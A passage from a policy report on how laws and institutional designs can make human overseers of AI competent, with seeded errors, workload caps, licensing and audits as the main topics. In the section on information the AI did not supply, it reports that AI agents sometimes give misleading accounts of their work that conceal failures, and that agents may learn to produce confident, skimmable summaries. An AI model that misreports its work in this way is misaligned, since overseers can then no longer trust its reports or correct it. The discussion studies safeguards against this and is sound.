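Cabral (2025) reads Article 26 as requiring overseers to have deeper and more specialised knowledge of the particular system than an employer's other staff need. This reading of "necessary" is sensible because an overseer has to recognise when that system fails. But the requirement still concerns knowledge of the AI more than of the task, and in the experiments described earlier it was mostly experience of the task that protected people from wrong advice.

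Deployers have other duties that would help a diligent overseer. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. A hospital could use the logs to find out how often its radiologists override the tool, but Article 26 does not require it to do so.

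#### Adding a person does not lower the risk class

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. A bank's lending tool would therefore not escape the classification just because it only advises and a loan officer signs every refusal. The rules require human oversight of high-risk systems.

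### The overseer whom nobody chose

Article 26 assumes that an organisation assigns someone to oversee the AI. When a junior doctor starts showing scans to a general-purpose chatbot without being asked, it is less clear who has which duties.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, whether a chatbot counts as high-risk depends first on how the provider describes it. It counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of service that rules out medical use is not enough if the advertising shows doctors using the chatbot. Any limits have to be clear in all of the provider's materials.

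If the provider has set such limits, responsibility may move to the user's side. A deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that officially adopted the chatbot for reading scans could therefore become responsible for the design duties in Article 14, which it would have little means of meeting. It is unclear whether one doctor's private use would have the same effect. The hospital's safest course is to forbid such use or to provide a tool that has been assessed.

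The Act does not cover most people who check a chatbot's answers at home, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 26 does not require a patient who asks about his own symptoms, or a worker who asks whether she may join a competitor, to be a competent overseer, nor does it give either of them a right to one.

### AI literacy since the 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, weakened the Act's general training duty. Article 4 originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later.

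Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. The measures should take account of what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. Under the new text, organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

According to *AI literacy*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the article requires no standardised course, certificate or AI officer, and supervisory authorities do not have to check organisations' measures regularly in advance. Organisations may choose anything from self-study to training in several stages. The regulator suggests three stages, covering the basics of AI, then the particular systems in use, then each person's role. It also advises organisations to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy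 can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

A company that shows all its staff a one-hour video about chatbots may have met Article 4, even if they forget it within a week. It would find it much harder to show that the video made anyone competent to oversee a hiring tool, as Article 26 requires. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendment did not change Article 26's wording on competence. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it also described the training obligations of high-risk deployers as remaining in place.

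Dropping the required level may do little harm. In the Boston University study, general warnings about AI transferred poorly from one task to another, and nobody has shown that a general course makes people catch more errors. It would do more harm if companies assumed the lighter duty was their only one.

### When the duties start

The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. A bank's credit-scoring tool will therefore come under Articles 14 and 26 eight months before a hospital's scan-reading tool that is high-risk because it is a medical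 device.

According to the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, the Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

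### Guidelines and standards that might define competence

The draft guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for such systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those guidelines could explain what "necessary competence" means.

Technical standards may also fill the gap. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards on several subjects, including human oversight. Such a standard can carry a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a provider who follows it has met the matching legal requirement. Following one is voluntary, but it is usually the easiest way to show compliance.

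The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the version from Germany's standards body, DIN, has sections on how much time an overseer has to react, on overload, and on what to do when nobody could intervene fast enough. It sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the event. It also has sections on training material for overseers and on testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness that Article 14 requires. But the only section headed as competency requirements concerns people who review biometric matches. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, so the text may still change.

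Other guidance is voluntary. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) is draft international guidance on human oversight. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, is written for companies. In its insulin pump example, a faulty sensor misreads the patient's blood, the AI proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it because no doctor has checked. The guide's measures for keeping overseers aware include a "forced error". Planting an occasional wrong output would at least show whether overseers notice it.

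#### Why compliance is hard to check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests do not suit a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but has no equally simple way to test whether the overseer will notice when to press it. The paper adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements, which would be even harder to test.

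Bauer makes the related argument that Article 14 requires a capability, but a regulator can see only procedure, such as whether the company appointed and trained somebody. He expects this to be a poor substitute, and thinks that until late 2027 providers and clients will mostly have to rely on contracts to establish whether a company's human backup is real. For example, a provider might promise to pay well above the client's loss if its oversight fails. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. His model of how courts would treat such promises uses assumed rather than estimated values.

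His point about procedure is sound, but capability can be measured. Suppose a hospital plants 30 wrong results among a radiologist's ordinary cases and she catches 24. Her catch rate on the test is 80 per cent, and her true rate is probably between about 61 and 92 per cent. This estimate is rough but far more informative than a certificate. Article 26 does not require deployers to run such a test.

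### Data protection law and the token reviewer

European data protection law already restricts decisions made without a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

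The GDPR therefore gives people two roles. A person can take a real part in a decision, which can keep it outside Article 22, or step in as a safeguard after a machine has decided. Green's objection that appeals burden people who have already been harmed applies to the second role.

Article 22 of the GDPR sets no qualifications for the people who review automated decisions. The EU's data protection regulators addressed this in guidelines first adopted in 2017, which require oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The AI Act later used similar wording, but neither text sets a test for competence.

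In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to rely on a nominal human decision-maker. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, had argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to answer for an automated refusal under Article 22.

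The ruling goes beyond the job title of the person who signs, which is an improvement. But it is hard to measure how strongly a loan officer draws on a score, since she may read every file and still agree with the score almost every time. It would be better to ask whether she considered the other evidence, as the regulators' guidelines suggest. The more accurate a score is, the more reason a careful officer has to follow it, and the more automatic her decisions will look.

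#### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

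The same Act relaxed the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without a human, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The stricter rules mainly protect sensitive data, such as health information. In many cases, the test therefore determines whether a person is owed these safeguards, rather than whether the decision may be automated.

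The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers must not routinely apply a system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it together with other factors. If an organisation's reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

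Records are important because a reviewer who writes down what she checked can defend herself, but she can also write down checks she did not make. To find out whether she made them, a regulator would have to compare her notes with the time she spent on the review, or see how she handles a case in which the system is wrong.

### A licensed decision-maker in California

A 2024 California law, SB 1120, does specify who is qualified. It applies to health insurers that use AI to decide whether to cover a treatment. The AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's clinical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation.

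The law is more specific than the AI Act. It requires a credential that anyone can look up, but the credential alone is not enough, because a licensed dermatologist may know little about heart surgery. It also lists what the reviewer has to read. It does not require the reviewer to know how the AI fails, and it sets no minimum time for each case, so an insurer could still press a well-qualified doctor to approve denials faster than she can read the files. That would break the duty to consider the patient's circumstances, but a regulator would have to look at how the doctors work to discover it. The law does allow the state to inspect the AI tool.

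The ban on AI acting by itself is aimed at decisions that withhold or alter care, where an uncorrected error is most likely to hurt a patient. A mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money.

In September 2026 California also banned employers from using AI alone to fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025. California's ban raises the same difficulty as Article 22, because a manager who signs whatever the software recommends is involved but may not have decided anything.

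### Utah's trial without a doctor for each prescription

Utah, by contrast, began a trial with the company Doctronic in January 2026 in which an AI system can renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. This is possible because the state's AI policy office can suspend certain rules for companies that test new products under an agreement with it. The trial covers renewals of common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, and excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse.

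Doctors reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could act by itself. After that, the system was supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. The human thus moves from being in the loop to being a backup as evidence builds up. Many practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expected to make a similar change.

Whether 250 cases are enough depends on how much harm a mistake can do. If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, because at that rate there is about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no errors in 250 renewals. Over 10,000 renewals, that rate would produce about 120 errors. Most might be trivial, but a dangerous interaction that occurs once in 5,000 renewals would probably not appear in the first 250. Passing uncertain cases to a doctor helps only if the AI flags as uncertain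 the cases it gets wrong.

California's and Utah's rules do not quite contradict each other, because California requires a professional when an insurer wants to withhold care that a doctor has recommended, while Utah waives that requirement when a patient wants to continue care that a clinician has already chosen. Requiring a doctor can also harm patients, such as one who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because she cannot get an appointment. Unlike a law that always requires a doctor, Utah's trial could produce evidence on this trade-off, provided that somebody independent tracks what happens to the patients.

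### Human judgment over weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets.

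The directive is more specific about preparation. Commanders and operators need training in what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. As a result, people exercise much of their judgment long before a battle, when they have time to think.

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set stricter limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and maintained that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. When Anthropic would not agree, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The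 dispute mattered partly because the directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so a promise to obey the law would not have given Anthropic the limit it wanted.

### The rules compared

The text of a law shows that a duty exists but not that it has any effect. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started to apply, so nobody can yet compare errors before and after them. The table lists the qualification each rule requires and how it is checked. Audit laws, which would test some of these systems from outside, belong in the discussion of oversight institutions.

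| Rule | Who must oversee | Qualification named | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns | Competence, training and authority, with no set test or licence | National authorities, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people, with exceptions for police and border work | The same | The same, and a draft standard has a section on reviewers' competency |
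| AI Act, Article 4 | Nobody in particular; it covers all staff who work with AI | No set level of AI literacy | Enforceable since August 2026, without regular advance checks |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone with a real part in the decision, or someone who intervenes on request | None in the article; regulators' guidelines require authority and competence | Complaints to regulators, and the courts |
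| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Someone whose involvement is meaningful | None in the Act; the regulator's guidance requires authority and competence | The regulator can ask for evidence that reviewers assessed the output |
| California's SB 1120 | A physician or other health professional | A licence, and competence in the clinical issue | The state can inspect the AI tool |
| Utah's prescription trial | Doctors for the first 250 renewals in each class, then for uncertain cases | A medical licence | Doctors' early reviews, under an agreement with the state |
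| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Training in what the system can and cannot do | Senior officials review most new weapons before development and fielding |

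## Licences, audits and other structures for qualified oversight

The AI Act lets employers judge for themselves whether an overseer is competent. In the United States, by contrast, federal rules specify which tests airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators must pass, and how often.

### How pilots and reactor operators stay qualified

An American airline captain must have passed a proficiency check within the past 12 months and, within the past six, either passed a check or completed an approved simulator course. The Federal Aviation Administration (2008) already used these intervals. The wording that took effect in March 2019, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, requires the yearly check to be in the type of aircraft the captain will fly. Pilots who miss a check lose their qualification, and the federal rules on eCFR require them to retrain to get it back.

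America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demands more of reactor operators, who must pass a written examination and an operating test. The examination covers subjects such as reactor physics, emergency procedures and how control and safety systems fail. The operating test includes a walk through the plant and exercises on a simulator or, with the NRC's approval, in the plant itself.

The licence covers only one plant. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before resuming. Operators retake a written examination every two years and an operating test every year. In the NRC's standard retraining programme, they practise once a year for a loss of coolant, the kind of accident that the Three Mile Island operators misread, and at least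 every two years for the failure of an automatic control system.

Rechecking pilots and reactor operators is close to what Bainbridge wanted for people who watch machines that rarely fail. The number of accidents these checks prevent is hard to estimate, because aircraft and reactors have many other safeguards and no regulator would exempt half its pilots to measure the effect.

### What a licence for AI overseers would contain

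A similar system for the radiologist who oversees the head-scan tool could use most of the nuclear rules, but the evidence varies a lot from rule to rule.

| Rule for reactor operators | Equivalent for the radiologist | Evidence from AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Examination on the plant and its physics | She finds bleeds on unmarked scans | Senior radiology residents resisted wrong advice far better than juniors |
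| Study of how safety systems fail | She learns which bleeds this tool tends to miss | Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors, but no trial compared them with untrained doctors |
| Minimum number of shifts each quarter | She regularly reads scans without the tool | Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without AI after their clinics introduced it, in a study that was not randomised |
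| Licence for one plant | Her approval covers one tool at one hospital | Warning students about one kind of ChatGPT error changed their checking, but a warning about another did not |
| Yearly operating test with emergencies | She works through a session in which the tool fails badly | Doctors did little better than chance when an AI was always wrong |

The nuclear model fits AI badly in one respect. A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, but a software company may update its tool every month, so a licence tied to one version would keep expiring. It would be more practical to test the radiologist's skill at long intervals and retest her knowledge of how the tool fails only after an update that changes how it fails.

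Economists who study occupational licensing object more broadly that it raises prices and keeps capable people out of the work. Autor makes a similar complaint about guilds of experts. Suppose a clinic's AI makes 400 errors in 20,000 cases. Nurses review each case for £4 and catch 60 per cent of the errors, while doctors charge £10 and catch 70 per cent. Requiring doctors would cost £120,000 more and catch 40 more errors, or £3,000 for each extra error, which is worth paying to catch a missed bleed but not a misfiled appointment.

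The requirement could even reduce the number of errors caught. If the clinic can find only enough doctors to review half the cases, those doctors will catch about 140 errors, compared with 240 for the nurses who reviewed every case.

The usual defence of licensing is that patients cannot judge an overseer's competence, and that people who live near a nuclear plant never chose its operators. This is a good argument for licensing work in which an error can do serious and irreversible harm to others, but it doesn't justify licensing a payroll clerk who tests her own script. A licence that anyone can earn by passing a performance test restricts entry less than one that requires a medical degree, and would let a clinic use any nurse who catches enough errors.

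Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's test car, had passed a written test and a driving test. Tests like these can show that someone is able to do the job, but an employer also needs to know how well that person does it during an ordinary shift.

### False threats in real luggage

Airports measure how well security screeners detect threats by using *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Airports usually do this to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software inserted it. If so, she inspects the X-ray again without the inserted image. If not, staff examine the bag itself. The software records every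 hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors, who, like airport screeners, spend most of their time looking at things that are fine.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which participants' miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people who rarely see a target look at fewer objects and conclude sooner that there is no target. Targets appear in well under 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The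 role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Airports add false threats to measure screeners' performance and, they hope, to keep them looking.

#### Whether the scores mean anything

Buser and colleagues tested the method on four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million inserted threats. They compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through security. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items. After adjustment for the difficulty of the test, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of catching the item. For a screener with a 79 per cent chance of catching it, that would mean a chance of about 85 per cent.

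The scores therefore give some indication of how well screeners find real threats, although screeners did better on the inserted images than in the covert tests. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

A score also has to be reliable, which here means that differences between screeners' scores reflect real differences in skill more than luck. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

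*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Buser and colleagues found that this standard formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 inserted threats were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first impression. Reliability would rise to about 0.82 with 200, according to the formula. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

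The method became less informative as scores rose. By the last half-year, an airport needed 189 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, up from 93 at the start, because so many screeners were catching nearly everything. They may have become more skilled or started to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

It is less clear that false threats make people better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a benefit from mixing known targets into a search, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such "catch trials" did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. The airport evidence supports using false threats to measure detection, but a hospital should not count on them to improve it.

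### Seeding errors into AI review

A hospital could apply the same method to its head-scan tool as follows:

1. It collects old scans on which the tool was wrong and later diagnoses have established the right answer.
2. It mixes them into the radiologists' ordinary queue, at a rate of about 2 per cent, and makes sure that no report on them can reach a patient's file.
3. It adds old scans on which the tool was right, so that it can also count mistaken overrides.
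4. It tells the radiologist straight after her decision that the case was a test, and whether she got it right.
5. It keeps replacing the cases, using errors that staff have recently discovered.

A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would see about one seeded error a day and reach 100 in five months. If she catches 80 of them, her true catch rate is probably between 72 and 88 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish her from a colleague who catches half, but too rough to rank her against one who catches 84.

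The third step matters because people are more reluctant to report anything when targets are rare, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Seeding may reverse both effects. Suppose the tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 real cases, and the radiologist corrects 8 of them but wrongly changes 5 correct results. If seeding makes her more suspicious, she might correct 12 errors but wrongly change 20 correct results. The hospital would see her catch rate rise from 40 to 60 per cent, but she would have gone from removing a net 3 errors to adding a net 8. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study could not measure false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles.

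Mitchell and colleagues call seeded errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. A break after one miss is harmless, but retraining would be excessive, since even a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors misses one in five. Five misses out of ten would be better grounds for retraining, because a reviewer that good would miss five or more only about 3 per cent of the time.

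Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on them. Reviewers who can recognise a planted case may save their attention for it. At one airport that Buser and colleagues mention, screeners thought about a third of the inserted images looked unrealistic. Screeners may also assume a bag is safe once the software confirms that it contains no false threat. Airports therefore still need covert tests. A hospital would still need to follow up its patients, especially since it can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

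### Limits on workload

EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. This limit protects them much more firmly than the "necessary support" in Article 26 of the AI Act, but regulators chose the number without much evidence. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time, and that many airports would find longer sessions practical. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The first drop was only 2 per cent, but the decline then accelerated.

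*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) calls for hard limits on how many cases a person may review each day wherever errors have severe consequences and nobody can verify the output mechanically. Naito argues that people remain liable for AI's errors but can check only so much, while competition keeps increasing AI output. As a result, past a certain point, people are responsible for work they have not read. Naito therefore wants to slow the AI to a speed people can keep up with.

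For example, suppose an AI makes 1,200 benefit decisions a day and a careful review takes six minutes. Someone who reviews for six hours a day can check 60, so the agency needs 20 reviewers. If it has only five and requires them to review every decision, they get 90 seconds per case. Capping each reviewer at 60 cases a day allows time for 300 careful reviews, but the agency must then either leave the other 900 decisions unreviewed or not let the AI make them.

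Naito would choose the second, which makes sense for accusations of fraud. It makes less sense for payments that people need this week, if the AI is usually right and an appeal can quickly correct a mistake. Naito's paper is a theoretical argument that has not passed peer review, and it doesn't estimate where the limit should be. An agency could find its own limit by planting errors and measuring the workload at which reviewers start to catch fewer of them.

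A hospital could also review fewer cases but choose them better. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches like concentrating on borderline grades, or working out where the AI tended to award marks unfairly. The four workshops were small and looked at how people experienced the work, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors. A hospital that reviews selectively should also check some randomly chosen cases, or it won't find errors in the cases it considers safe.

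Naito would ban approving cases in batches, whereas Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an AI agent finish a unit of work and present it for review as a whole. The proposals conflict less than they seem to. An official who approves 50 unrelated benefit refusals with one click saves time by not reading the files. But a programmer who sees twelve related edits together may understand them better than if she had approved each separately, because a bug often lies in how the edits fit together.

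### Information the AI did not supply

Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work, including reports that conceal failures. They propose checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of what it did. Before an agent deletes files, for example, the approval screen could show the exact command and a list of the affected files, both produced by ordinary software that the agent cannot edit.

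Giving overseers information that doesn't come from the AI has some of the best support from real work of all the design proposals here. Allegheny County's hotline staff, who had their own information about each family, could often resist faulty risk scores, whereas Jason Lemkin seems to have relied on the Replit agent's statement that his data was gone.

Independent information takes time to read, so it works best when reviewers have fewer approvals to make. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits in advance on what an agent may do alone, using software to check anything that needs no judgment, and asking a person only about consequential steps. An automatic classifier such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode could help sort the steps that need a person from those that don't.

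### Keeping the overseer's skill

Mitchell and colleagues worry mainly that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They also warn that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

They propose regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long or high-stakes jobs over several people. They also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved, and to drop productivity targets that reward speed. Some of these measures would still work after an overseer's judgment has slipped, since a scheduled break doesn't depend on her noticing that she is tired.

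Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test their proposals. Some of these have been used for longer elsewhere, such as rotation at airport checkpoints. They also recommend cognitive forcing, on which the evidence is mixed. They concede that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less, which gives companies a reason not to build such systems.

Practising without AI can also mean worse care for patients if the AI is useful. If it raises adenoma detection by 9 percentage points, as in one of the colonoscopy trials, doing one examination in ten without it lowers overall detection by about 0.9 points. A radiologist can avoid this loss by reading a scan alone and then checking it with the AI. In a colonoscopy, the doctor has to spot growths as they pass, so a hospital could use recordings or a simulator for practice instead.

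### Three layers in one hospital

One radiologist cannot do all of this oversight alone. Gaube and colleagues divide it into three layers and apply them to a hospital that uses AI to read head scans.

| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists who report the scans | The tool's output on each patient | Override it, look again, ask a colleague, alert the stroke team |
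| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, changes after an update | Retrain the tool, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Audits, incident reports and patients' claims | Order changes, impose penalties or withdraw certification |

Suppose the tool normally misses two bleeds a month, then misses eight in the month after the hospital changes its scanners. Eight radiologists might each see one miss and think nothing unusual had happened, but the safety staff see all eight. If the true rate were still two a month, eight or more misses would occur in only about one month in 900, so the staff have good reason to restrict the tool while they investigate.

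The systemic layer depends on the real-time one, because the safety staff learn of a miss only if a radiologist reports it or the patient later turns out to have had a bleed. If the radiologists have stopped looking carefully, the monthly figures may improve at first. When there are several layers, everyone can also assume that somebody else is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they tried their template on a hiring process with two designated overseers, and it may also have arisen at Sullivan & Cromwell. They tried the template on four kinds of work and found that it clarified who was responsible for what, but they have no data on whether it reduced harm.

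Informal contact may matter as much as formal reporting. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that professionals develop their expertise by dealing with one another, and that an AI that sounds certain may discourage them from asking a colleague. She also wants them to work with developers and the people their decisions affect. For example, a patient whose headache has got worse may be the first to know that an AI tool was wrong.

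Someone must also be able to switch the tool off without a long dispute. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, argues that agencies need named officials with the power to suspend a system, and should arrange this before they start using it.

### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green's proposal would apply before any of these layers. A government agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

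An agency could supply the evidence by testing officials, the algorithm and the two together. It would need about 3,200 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10 to 8 per cent. A state unemployment office could manage that, but a small town's housing department would have to share a trial with others. The agency would also have to know the right answers, which is easier for benefit fraud than for a prison sentence.

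The proposal's great advantage is that it puts the burden on the organisation that chose the system, before anyone gets hurt. Michigan's MIDAS system would surely have failed such a trial. But delay also hurts people if the existing procedure is worse than the new system, and agencies rarely have to prove that their officials make good decisions without algorithms. A limited trial with every decision reviewed, as in the first stage of Utah's prescription scheme, would reduce both risks. The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time a long trial ends, so the agency would need to retest part of the system after major updates.

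### Outside auditors, and who checks them

An agency that tests its own oversight may be biased towards the results it wants, so some lawmakers want outsiders to do the checking. Illinois has an AI audit law. In California, the 2025 version of the bill SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits. A separate Californian proposal would create a register of AI auditors and let people report auditors' misconduct.

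In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

A buyer can use a register to find out who the auditors are, but not whether they are any good. To address this, SB 813 proposed that a public official approve the certifiers. Even then, if several approved bodies compete for developers' fees, a developer can choose the most lenient one, and it has more reason to do so when the certificate protects it in court.

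Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar conflict of interest for decades. In 1993, the NRC proposed to stop requiring every operator to pass an NRC-run requalification examination, and to have plants submit their own tests instead (Federal Register, 1994). Under the current rules, plant companies may write and grade even an operator's first written examination, although they have an interest in their operators passing.

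The NRC must approve companies' licensing examinations in advance. It can also run the examinations itself instead of letting a company do so, and it can give the requalification tests. A public body that knows how to run the test can judge the companies that run it much better. Under an NRC inspection procedure, inspectors aim to watch both the control room and the retraining every quarter, though they may postpone a visit.

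AI audits could work the same way. A regulator could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them, collect the fees itself and repeat a sample of audits. It could also test auditors by planting faults in a system and counting how many they find. An auditor who finds only three out of ten should not certify anything important, even if they are registered.

Embedded evaluators could see far more than an auditor who visits once a year, including problems that arise during training. A promise alone doesn't settle the terms their independence depends on, such as whether the company can dismiss them and whether they may publish their findings without its consent. Evaluators who work alongside the company's staff for years may also come to share its outlook.

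Embedded evaluators and model certifiers would both examine the company that builds the AI, so neither would discover that a hospital gives its radiologists 400 scans a shift. Someone independent has to inspect the hospital to find that out, preferably with access to its seeded-error results.

### The designs compared

| Design | Main cost | What it is best at catching | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
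| Licence with regular rechecks | Years of training, fewer available overseers | People who lack the skill | Long use in aviation and nuclear power, none for AI overseers |
| Seeded errors | A small share of each reviewer's time, and the work of collecting cases | Reviewers who have stopped noticing known kinds of error | Scores predicted covert-test results at one airport, with mixed evidence that seeding improves detection |
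| Caps on cases or time | More reviewers, or less use of AI | Errors that people miss when rushed or tired | Some data from airport screeners, and no established limit for AI review |
| Independent information | Time to read it | Outputs that conflict with the facts | Hotline staff with their own information resisted faulty scores |
| Practice without AI | Slower work, and sometimes worse results during practice | Loss of skill before an emergency | Little direct evidence |
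| Three layers | Staff, records and coordination | Drift and other patterns that no individual sees | The template clarified roles, with no data on harm |
| Proof before deployment | A large trial and a delay | Systems that review cannot make good enough | Trials such as MASAI show that such testing is possible |
| Outside audits and embedded evaluators | Fees, access and a regulator able to check the auditors | Faults that the organisation overlooks or hides | No results yet on whether they improve human review |

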